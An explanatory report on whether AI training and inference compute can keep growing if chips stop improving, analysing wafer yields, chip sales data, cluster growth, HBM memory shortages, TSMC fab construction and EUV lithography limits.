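# Can AI compute keep growing without better chips? Fab expansion, data-centre construction and chip lifetimes

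## What would it mean for compute to grow without better chips?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which the field calls compute. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. AI companies have obtained more compute every year by buying better chips, which perform more operations per dollar, and by buying far more of them. They usually do both in the same order to the same supplier, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the growth came from each.

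Chips could stop becoming better value while factories kept making more of them. Growth in compute would then depend on how much silicon the factories can process, how fast builders can put up data centres and power plants, how long old chips keep working and, above all, how much money buyers have.

### From a wafer to a working accelerator

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Nvidia (2022) lists the peak speed of its H100 chip as about 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 10^15 FLOP/s, in a 16-bit number format. (FLOP measures work done and FLOP/s measures speed.) Analysts compare other chips with the H100, so a stock of a million H100-equivalents has the same peak speed as a million H100s, whatever chips it contains.

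Engineers first design a chip for one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. This takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*. The fab, or chip factory, then builds the chip on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etches the pattern into the layer beneath. It repeats this layer after layer, over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips.

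Another plant usually cuts the wafer into rectangular dies and tests them. An H100 die measures 814 mm², close to the largest that the machines can print, and by simple geometry about 60 whole dies fit on a wafer. Many have defects, and the research group Epoch AI assumes in the *Methodology* behind its estimates of chip components that 50–85% of dies at advanced nodes pass their tests. That leaves about 30 to 50 working dies per wafer. Epoch AI puts the price of a wafer of this class at about $17,500, so each working die costs roughly $350 to $600.

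A logic die is of little use for AI without memory that can supply data as fast as the die can calculate. TSMC therefore mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin silicon wiring layer, a technique that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls a critical chokepoint. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13–14%.

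The finished package goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. The owner also needs networking, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power equipment, a building and land, all of which Epoch AI's *FAQ* leaves out of its chip costs. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Installation takes time, so at any time more chips have been sold than are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months.

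### What a training run's compute consists of

The compute of any training run is the product of five factors:

*training compute = FLOP/s per mm² of silicon × mm² produced and still in service × share used by the run × duration × utilisation*

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. The equation is true by definition, so any proposal for getting more compute has to raise at least one of its five quantities.

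This example uses round numbers for the end of 2025. An H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s on an 814 mm² die, or about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s per mm². If the 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation had all been H100s, their dies would have covered 1.3 × 10^10 mm², or 13,000 square metres, which is less than two football pitches. The other three values below are illustrative assumptions.

| Factor | Round value | Room to grow if chips stop improving |
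|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per mm² | 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | None |
| Silicon in service | 1.3 × 10^10 mm² | No fixed ceiling, but it takes more wafers and data centres, or longer service lives |
| Share used by the run | 1% | 100-fold at the very most, with every other use of AI switched off |
| Duration | 100 days (8.6 × 10^6 seconds) | A few-fold, if the developer can wait |
| Utilisation | 40% | 2.5-fold at the very most |

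The product is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a realistic size for a training run, since Epoch AI gives roughly the same figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run on its list. Developers have disclosed little about more recent runs.

With the first factor fixed, a developer could still make a training run larger by raising the factors in the bottom three rows, none of which requires a new chip. A run that used 10% of the world's stock instead of 1%, lasted 200 days instead of 100 and raised utilisation to 60% would be 30 times as large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for notable models has grown by 4.1 times a year since 2010. At that pace, a 30-fold increase would cover about two and a half years of growth.

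It would also be hard to get. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, for research and serving customers as well as training. In one scenario from the same analysis, the two leading developers start with a fifth of world compute and expand a third faster than the world does. They hold about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow no faster than everyone else.

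Without better chips, compute can keep growing over any long period only if the amount of silicon in service grows. That amount can grow even when annual purchases stay level, as long as owners install more each year than they retire.

Comparisons of chips over time have to use the same number format, or they will count gains from shorter numbers as improvements in the hardware. A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the throughput. Nvidia advertised the H100 as about six times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but a factor of two came from a new 8-bit format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 was a little over three times as fast, on a slightly smaller die. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room to go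 further.

### Three different stalls

People who say that chips might "stop improving" can mean that the process node freezes, that the chip design freezes, or that the price per FLOP stops falling. These are different events. What connects them is a small piece of arithmetic:

*price of a FLOP/s = cost of a mm² of silicon, packaged and sold ÷ FLOP/s per mm²*

The price of a unit of compute is the chip's price divided by its performance. A better process node or chip design raises performance, but the price of compute also depends on the chip's price, which includes memory, packaging and the seller's profit.

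If the node freezes, fabs stop packing transistors more densely, but designers can still do more with the transistors they have. Something close to this has already happened with Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. The Next Platform reported that Nvidia was unable to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for Blackwell and used a refined version of the older 4-nanometre process instead. At the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia (2024) presented the new GPU as two full-sized dies merged into one, with 208 billion transistors on more than 1,600 mm². The H100 generation had 80 billion on 814 mm², so density rose by only about 30%.

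Yet the price of computation fell. In Epoch AI's price data for late 2025, the GB200, a Blackwell chip, offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the later GB300 offered 2.33 times as much. (The measure weights operations by their bit length, so shorter numbers do not inflate it.) This is probably partly because the die makes up so little of the price a buyer pays, so a second die adds a lot of speed at little extra cost. The five-factor equation counts that second die as more silicon area, not as better silicon.

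A frozen design means that manufacturers keep making the same chip. This can happen even while fabs improve, because each design is made for one node and engineers must rework it before it can use a newer one. In 2024, TSMC was already earning billions from 3-nanometre wafers while Nvidia's customers were still buying H100s, which use an older node. The price of a frozen design can still fall. Epoch AI models the H100 as costing $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and after inflation a dollar bought about 25% more of the same chip.

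Prices may have a lot further to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the parts of an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, cost about $3,480, less than a seventh of the chip's 2025 price. The difference has to cover design costs, but much of it is profit, which competition could reduce. Google, which pays its manufacturing partners rather than Nvidia, gets nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar from one of its TPUs. Epoch warns that this comparison favours Google, because an outside buyer would have to pay a margin on top. In any case, cutting margins would lower prices only once.

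The remaining case is a flat price for compute, which can occur even while nodes and designs both advance. This happens if the cost of a square millimetre of chip rises as fast as its speed, for example because memory becomes more expensive or sellers keep the gain. Rental prices can even rise. According to Epoch AI, hourly GPU prices went up by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when chips were still improving but were in short supply.

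There is also a short precedent for compute growing fast while its price stayed nearly flat. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar across all the chips that Epoch AI tracks improved by only 6% a year. Quarterly spending on them, in 2025 dollars, rose from under $4 billion to about $27 billion, and the computing capacity bought each quarter also grew roughly sevenfold. The precedent is imperfect because the average includes the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The period ended when Blackwell chips took over and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year.

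From here on, we consider the case where the price per FLOP stays flat, because that price determines whether a fixed budget buys more compute next year than it did this year. In the simplest version, neither speed per square millimetre nor cost per square millimetre changes. The flat price applies to new capacity, so an owner who runs the same chip for eight years instead of four still gets more operations from the purchase, but also pays for more electricity.

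### Why cheap computation mattered

The question matters particularly in AI because a well-known explanation for the success of the field's methods is that they exploit computation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that do this beat methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. In chess, the massive search that defeated Kasparov in 1997 outperformed approaches that tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

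Sutton attributed this to the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". He argued that researchers tend to work as if the compute available to them were constant, in which case human knowledge would be one of the only ways to make progress. But he said that massively more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

Better chips let compute grow without a bigger budget. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016, so a laboratory with the same budget could do seventeen times as much. If the price of computation had not fallen, it would have needed seventeen times the budget. More chips can supply the same number of operations as better chips, but someone has to pay full price for each additional chip, as well as for the buildings and electricity.

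Sutton's argument therefore combines a claim about methods with a claim about hardware, and a flat price for compute would affect only the claim about hardware. Search and learning would still improve with more compute, but researchers would no longer benefit from waiting for it to get cheaper. A laboratory with a level budget would have constant compute, as Sutton thought researchers wrongly assumed they had, and would depend mainly on new ideas to make progress. A company that could keep multiplying its spending would continue much as before until the money ran out.

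Sutton's hardware claim may no longer have explained much of the growth in AI compute by the time he made it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth of training compute since 2010 primarily to larger supercomputers, which companies can buy without waiting for better chips. The more that growth already depended on buying more chips, the less it would slow if the price of compute stopped falling.

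## How much of past growth came from more chips rather than better ones?

About half of the growth in the largest AI clusters' computing power from 2019 to early 2025 came from using more chips, and roughly half from using faster ones. If one counts dollars instead of chips, higher spending explains about 70% of the growth and cheaper computation the other 30%. Which measure matters depends on what would limit the industry once chips stopped improving.

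### Counting the chips

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026), the latest estimate of overall growth, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and companies rushed to buy it. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no sales of it by the end of its July quarter.

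Chip makers seldom disclose how many units they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from its revenue. It divides Nvidia's quarterly AI computing revenue among chip models, mostly based on the company's comments about its earnings, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. Nvidia has provided one good check on these estimates by stating that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. In Epoch AI's January 2026 sales database, the H100 and H200 total 4.3 million and Blackwell chips 2.5 million. The estimated total of 6.8 million is very close to Nvidia's 7 million, though the split between generations is somewhat off.

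Figures for other makers are less certain than Nvidia's. The database's 90% intervals for Nvidia's main chips are mostly within 20% of the central estimate, but according to its notes, some of the Amazon numbers are "more speculative" and the Huawei intervals should not be taken too literally. Coverage also changes over time. Nvidia's figures start in 2022, Google's start late that year, and the other makers' start only in 2024, when they already account for a quarter of the capacity in the table. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) includes the jump from adding these makers, so comparisons that begin in 2024 are more reliable.

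The database lists both the number of AI chips sold and their total computing power. In the first quarter of 2024, the five companies it covers sold about 1.75 million chips with the combined power of 0.92 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2025, they sold 2.70 million chips with the combined power of 3.89 million H100s. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew 4.2-fold in eighteen months, while the number of chips grew only 1.5-fold, because the average chip sold became 2.7 times as powerful.

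That seems to be evidence against the idea that compute can keep growing without better chips, but chips in 2025 were often larger than chips in 2024. A Blackwell GPU has two full-sized dies, which give it twice as much silicon as an H100.

Between the same two quarters, the computing power Nvidia sold grew about 4.2-fold, while the number of chips grew 1.5-fold. The number of dies in those chips grew 2.8-fold, from 0.69 million to 1.92 million, so computing power per die grew only 1.5-fold. Part of that gain came from Nvidia almost ending sales of the H20, a deliberately slowed chip, rather than from better silicon. In 8-bit arithmetic, the format the database uses for its comparisons, a Blackwell die is only about 26% faster than an H100 die.

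If Nvidia had frozen its design in early 2024 and used all this silicon for H100s, it would have sold 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 instead of 2.4 million, assuming it could get the memory and packaging. That is about a fifth less computing power. The higher price would have been a much bigger problem than the lost supply. Buyers actually paid about $39 billion, but the same computing power would have cost them about $59 billion in H100s at the database's price of $25,000 each.

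Google's TPUs are a more recent example. Venkat Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), estimate that Broadcom, which supplies most of these chips, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the mix also shifted to more powerful models. At the second quarter's average speed, the same 800,000 chips would have supplied about 1.65 million, so most of the increase came from shipping more chips. This is only one quarter, though, and a change in the product mix can make the average chip faster even if no new chip has been developed. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom began production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i, in its third fiscal quarter, which may explain part of the shift.

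### The leading clusters with chips frozen in 2019

Industry-wide sales data do not go back very far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers a longer period for the machines on which developers train their largest models. The researchers collected public information on about 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that started running between January 2019 and March 2025 and were among the world's ten fastest when they did.

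The 16-bit performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips grew 1.6-fold (1.5 to 1.8), and performance per chip also grew 1.6-fold (1.5 to 1.7). AI chips in general improved more slowly, by 1.38-fold a year in the same format. This is probably because the owners of leading clusters buy the best chips available.

The record begins in 2019, when the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips and a peak of 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It ends in March 2025 with xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s and a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Peak performance rose 57-fold because Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast.

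If Nvidia had never improved on the V100 and xAI had still bought 200,000 chips, Colossus would have reached 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, one eighth of its actual speed. At the historical growth rate, closing that gap would take a little over two years. To match the real Colossus, xAI would have needed about 1.6 million V100s. At Summit's power use per chip, they would have drawn around 750 megawatts, compared with 300 for the real Colossus.

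Summit was unusually large for its time, so the two end points understate how fast the typical leading system grew. On the fitted trend, performance grew 2.5-fold a year, or about 240-fold over six years. If the number of chips had grown just as much but each chip had not improved, performance would have grown about 17-fold.

But it is odd to assume that companies would have bought the same number of chips, because newer chips cost more. A company that could not buy H100s could have bought a larger number of V100s with the same money. The cost of hardware in the leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year, faster than the number of chips. If buyers had spent the same amounts at a flat price per FLOP, performance would also have grown 1.9-fold a year, or about 47-fold in six years, leaving them less than two years behind where they actually ended up. This version fits the flat-price case better,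 although it assumes that factories could have made the additional chips and that owners could have powered them.

The largest sites have kept getting larger since that dataset ended. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

Training compute grew faster than the clusters did because developers also trained for longer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest companies' systems grew 3.0-fold a year, measured in the fastest number format available on each chip. Training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2-fold annual growth, in line with the observed growth in training compute. Runs will not keep lengthening at this rate, because the largest would take about 16 months by 2030, longer than the optimal duration according to earlier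 research that the paper cites. Instead of training for that long, a developer would do better to start later with newer methods and machines.

### The price of a FLOP

The performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025 and their cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year. This figure is rough because Pilz and colleagues had to model the price of most systems from the number and type of chips. They expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases.

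The sales database gives a more recent figure for chips alone. Among the chips with a listed price, an H100-equivalent cost an average of about $22,900 in the first quarter of 2024, $15,200 a year later and $13,100 in the third quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar therefore improved about 1.45-fold a year over those eighteen months. The January 2026 edition keeps the price of each Nvidia model the same in every quarter, so this trend comes entirely from buyers moving from one model to another and leaves out any discounts or mark-ups.

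The fall came mainly from one change of generation. An H100-equivalent of computing power cost about $38,000 when bought as A100s, $25,000 as an H100, $14,600 as a B200 (the first Blackwell in the database) and $17,000 as the later B300. The B300 has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but a higher price. It does better on the bit-weighted measure, probably because that measure includes its faster 4-bit arithmetic. The price of an H100-equivalent also rose with Google's newer chip, from about $4,400 for the TPU v6e to $5,000 for the v7, because the v7 is listed as 2.5 times as fast but 2.9 times as expensive. Buyers may still choose the newer chip for its memory or because they need fewer chips.

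The table compares these results. The last column uses logarithms to show each source's share of growth, because the two sources multiply. Two equal factors therefore get equal shares.

| Record and unit of quantity | Growth in capacity | From quantity | From improvement | Share from quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading clusters, yearly, 2019–2025, in chips | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.6× | About half |
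| Leading clusters, yearly, 2019–2025, in dollars | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× | 70% |
| All AI chips sold, Q1 2024 to Q3 2025, in chips | 4.2× | 1.5× | 2.7× | 30% |
| Nvidia's AI chips, Q1 2024 to Q3 2025, in dies | 4.2× | 2.8× | 1.5× | 72% |
| TPUs, Q2 to Q3 2026, in chips | 2.0× | 1.65× | 1.2× | 72% |

The third row is the outlier, mostly because makers were putting more silicon into each chip. The second row is the most useful for estimating what happens at a flat price. It implies that buyers would have to increase their spending 2.5-fold a year, instead of 1.9-fold, to keep up the old rate of growth.

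### Why inference gained more than the FLOP/s suggest

All of these figures measure peak arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed often isn't what limits inference (running a trained model for its users), and newer chips have improved at inference by more than their FLOP/s indicate. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

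A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it does only a little arithmetic with each parameter. An operator can serve many users together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But each conversation also has its own cache of intermediate results from the text so far, which the chip has to read separately. As conversations get longer, the arithmetic units spend more of their time waiting for memory.

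AI agents make this worse because they work through long tasks in many steps and keep a growing record as they go. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such work now dominates inference traffic. Its benchmark for coding agents has contexts of up to a million tokens, with more than 95% of the input already in the cache. The chip does not have to process that text again, but the system has to store it and deliver it quickly. A large model also has to run on several chips at once, so the connections between them are important.

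Li's Inference Performance Index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), therefore accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. No single index can suit every use, because, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), the memory bandwidth and capacity agents need per unit of arithmetic vary considerably with the task, the model's design and how the operator runs it. An operator serving many simultaneous users in short conversations would see a smaller gain than 4.6-fold.

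The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same FLOP/s, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of memory. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. The sales database counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent, so it doesn't capture this improvement.

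Freezing the whole chip would therefore reduce inference capacity more than raw compute. If half of the 2.6-fold growth in raw compute came from quantity, as in the leading clusters, then with frozen chips both raw compute and inference capacity would have grown about 1.6-fold in the year. Raw compute would have ended the year below its actual level by a factor of 1.6, and inference capacity by a factor of 2.9. The inference shortfall matters for developers' finances because their customers pay for inference.

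A flat price per FLOP is a milder condition, because chips can still improve in other ways. With the H200, engineers got much more inference out of an unchanged processor by improving the memory around it. If logic stalled but memory kept improving, the cost of serving users could keep falling for some time while the cost of training stayed flat. Training would gain less because it processes many tokens in parallel and so depends less on memory speed.

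### The long record of silicon

The number of chips in leading AI clusters grew 1.6-fold a year. The world's output of silicon has grown far more slowly in recent decades. According to the industry association SEMI, the total area of silicon wafers shipped for all kinds of chips was about 5.6 billion square inches in 2000, 9.4 billion in 2010 and a record 14.7 billion in 2022, before falling to 12.3 billion in 2024. Even from 2000 to the 2022 peak, growth averaged only about 4.5% a year.

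AI chip production could grow so much faster because it started from a very small base. At 30 to 50 working dies per wafer, the 1.9 million dies that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 took between 38,000 and 64,000 wafers. Worldwide shipments in 2024 were equivalent to about 28 million wafers of the same size per quarter, so Nvidia's processors used around 0.2% of the world's silicon. Including their memory, which is made on other wafers, would raise that share considerably, but it would still be small.

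Most of the world's wafers, however, go through older factories that cannot make AI chips. AI already uses a far larger share of leading-edge wafers than of wafers overall, and as that share rises, it has less left to gain by displacing phones and other products. Once little is left to displace, growth has to come from new factories.

The industry could increase chip production faster than the historical 4.5%. For most of that period chips kept improving, so customers got more computation every year from about the same area of silicon, and chip makers had little reason to expand faster. They would have a much stronger reason if chips stopped improving while demand for computation kept rising.

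## How fast can the output of AI chips grow?

AI companies can get more chips by taking over factory capacity that now serves phones and computers, or by waiting for chipmakers to build more. Taking over capacity is quick, but AI will probably have nearly all the capacity on the most important process node by 2027. Building more takes years, and towards 2030 the pace of growth will depend largely on ASML, which expects to make enough EUV tools to raise the world's total by roughly a quarter a year.

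### Taking wafers from phones

TSMC began selling wafers made on N3, its 3-nanometre node, in 2023, mainly to makers of phones and PCs such as Apple. In 2026, the main families of AI chips are moving to N3, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the chip supply chain, estimates that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027 (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*). These figures include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers.

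AI can gain only so much by taking a larger share of N3 wafers. If total N3 output stayed the same, raising AI's share from 60% to 86% would give it 1.43 times as many wafers, and going from 86% to 100% would multiply that by 1.16. Together that is a 1.67-fold increase, or about seven months of growth at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. After that, AI's supply of N3 wafers could grow only as fast as total N3 output.

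Chiam and colleagues also estimate how many AI chips TSMC could make from wafers meant for phones. Phones use about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If TSMC used 25% of them for AI chips instead, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. With 5%, it could make only about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPUs.

The larger scenario works out at six or seven Rubins per wafer. A wafer holds 30 to 50 working dies of the largest size, enough for 15 to 25 Rubins at two dies each. The scenario's figure is probably lower because each Rubin also needs its share of processors and switches, which Nvidia makes on N3 too. At six or seven per wafer, all the phone wafers of 2026 would yield about 2.8 million Rubins. The five largest sellers of AI chips sold about that many chips in a single quarter of 2025, though a Rubin is much more powerful than those chips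 were.

Many phone makers are moving to N2, the next node, partly because they had planned to and partly because N3 capacity is so tight. Unless AI companies freeze their chip designs and stay on N3, they will compete with phone makers for capacity again when their own chips move to N2.

Older factories could also supply AI chips. TSMC still earns about a tenth of its wafer revenue from its 7-nanometre node, on which Nvidia made the A100. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says a return to that node is possible if compute becomes valuable enough, but unlikely. He argues that comparing FLOP/s understates how far old chips have fallen behind, because data moves far more slowly between the chips running a large model than within each chip. When serving two large Chinese models at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell outperforms the H100's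 generation about 20-fold, although both use the same class of node.

That example also weakens Patel's case a little. If the node didn't cause the 20-fold gain, engineers could presumably achieve some of it with a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts that some of the improvements would carry over, but not all. Such a chip would still need more silicon and electricity for the same work.

### Three wafers of memory for one

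Analysts often count AI chips by the electricity they need. Patel estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers made on the 5-nanometre node and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Almost three quarters of the wafers are for memory.

The number is so high because HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM chips, needs more wafer capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM. According to Chiam and colleagues, it needs roughly three times as much, and the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the version in Rubin. This is partly because every chip in the stack needs space for vertical connections to its neighbours, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack.

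Chip designers accept this because HBM is much faster. The processor exchanges data with its memory along its edges, whose length is limited. Patel calculates that one stack of HBM4 takes up 11 to 13 mm of edge and delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less.

Memory makers can shift wafers from phones and PCs to AI, as TSMC does, but a wafer yields only a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. In the most extreme case that Chiam and colleagues consider, shipments of consumer devices fall by half, which frees 14% of the world's DRAM. That is about 1.6 times as many bits as the HBM that AI needs in 2026, but the same wafers would make only enough HBM to meet about half of that need.

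A fall that large is possible but is not the firm's main forecast. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer shipments to fall by 10–15%, and a 10% fall would free only about 3% of DRAM. Patel is more pessimistic about phones, expecting sales to drop from about 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be cheap models, which contain less memory, so the memory used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than phone sales.

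Memory makers also have less reason to favour AI now. HBM was once more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but the shortage has raised ordinary DRAM prices so much that margins on it now match or exceed those on HBM contracts. Buyers who want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it when they negotiate for 2027.

New memory fabs will not help much before late 2027 or 2028. Patel says this is because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building. They started again only after prices had risen for some months, and a fab takes about two years to build. In the meantime, Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan that made older kinds of chips. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, reports that SK Hynix and Micron expect the shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030.

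Freezing the design of AI chips would ease the shortage somewhat. Nvidia is raising the memory per GPU by 50% from Blackwell to Rubin and roughly another fourfold with Rubin Ultra. If memory per chip stayed constant, the same output of HBM would equip many more chips than under current plans.

Packaging is less of a problem than it was a few years ago, when CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processor and memory, was the main bottleneck. Chiam and colleagues now describe it as tight but easing, because TSMC has no reason to package more chips than its N3 lines can make. Packaging is also easier to move elsewhere. Nvidia has used the American company Amkor for some H200s, and Google and Amazon are starting to adopt a rival technique from Intel.

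### From an empty site to a working fab

Chipmakers can shift only so many wafers from other products to AI. To supply more, they have to add fab capacity, which requires a building, machines and time to get the process working.

The building takes the longest, at two to three years by Patel's estimate, compared with less than a year for a data centre. The difficult part is the cleanroom, where the wafers are processed. A single particle there can ruin a chip, so the ventilation replaces all the air about every three seconds. TSMC and the memory makers have run out of cleanroom space, so even if they had more machines in 2026 and 2027, they would have nowhere to put them.

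The chipmaker has to order the machines long before the building is ready. EUV machines take more than a year to arrive, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML used to spend about 22 weeks building and testing each one and is trying to cut this to 15 or 16, partly by doing fewer tests. It then takes the machine apart, flies it to the customer in many planeloads, reassembles it and retests it, which Patel says takes many months.

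After that, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. This can matter as much as new machines. Raising the yield from 50% to 85%, the range Epoch AI assumes for advanced nodes, would give 70% more working dies from the same number of wafers.

TSMC's second fab in Arizona is due to start volume production at least 15 months after its building was finished. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, chief executive C.C. Wei said that construction was complete. By October the company was moving tools in, and it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.

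Building on an existing site with a proven process can be faster. In October 2026, TSMC decided to add another N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and to begin volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later, though it may have prepared part of the site beforehand. Developing a new node as well takes much longer. Wei puts the time from development to large-scale production at five to seven years for A14, the node after N2.

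TSMC is also getting more output from its existing fabs. It is converting 5-nanometre machines to N3, moving some N3 steps to other fabs and closing two old fabs to make space. Chiam and colleagues expect N3 lines to run at more than 100% of nominal capacity in late 2026. These measures raise output sooner than building a new fab would, but each has a limit, and every converted machine lowers the output of another node.

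TSMC doesn't publish the price of a single fab, but we can estimate it roughly from the company's plans. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which would pay for "probably additional four or more fabs", including packaging plants. That is an average of up to $25 billion each. A leading wafer fab might cost more than the average because packaging plants are simpler, and American sites are more expensive than Taiwanese ones.

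At the same meeting, TSMC raised its 2026 capital spending from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% for advanced nodes. At $25 billion per fab, the advanced-node share would pay for about two fabs a year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company kept this budget even though it raised its sales growth forecast to 44%.

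TSMC's spending will probably rise in 2027. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the October meeting, lists forecasts from $75 billion, the average in a Bloomberg survey, to $90 billion, from the bank UBS. These are 21% to 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 range. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction and plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. At $25 billion each, 20 fabs would cost $500 billion, about six years of spending at the 2027 forecasts. Either most of them are much cheaper than that, or TSMC will take many years to fill them with machines.

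TSMC doesn't expect its expansion to meet demand any time soon. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC's Wei described the gap between supply and demand as still large. Customers keep raising their orders while TSMC expands, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

### The lithography ceiling

Cleanrooms are the main limit in 2026 and 2027. Patel expects chipmaking machines to become the main limit once the new cleanrooms are ready, and EUV tools in particular by 2028 or 2029. Patel's estimate of how much AI capacity these tools could support is simple enough to check.

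An N3 wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, and about 20 of them need EUV. The 55,000 N3 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips therefore go through an EUV tool 1.1 million times. The memory and the 5-nanometre wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes. A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

*75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% ≈ 590,000 passes a year*

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5 tools for each gigawatt of chips made per year.

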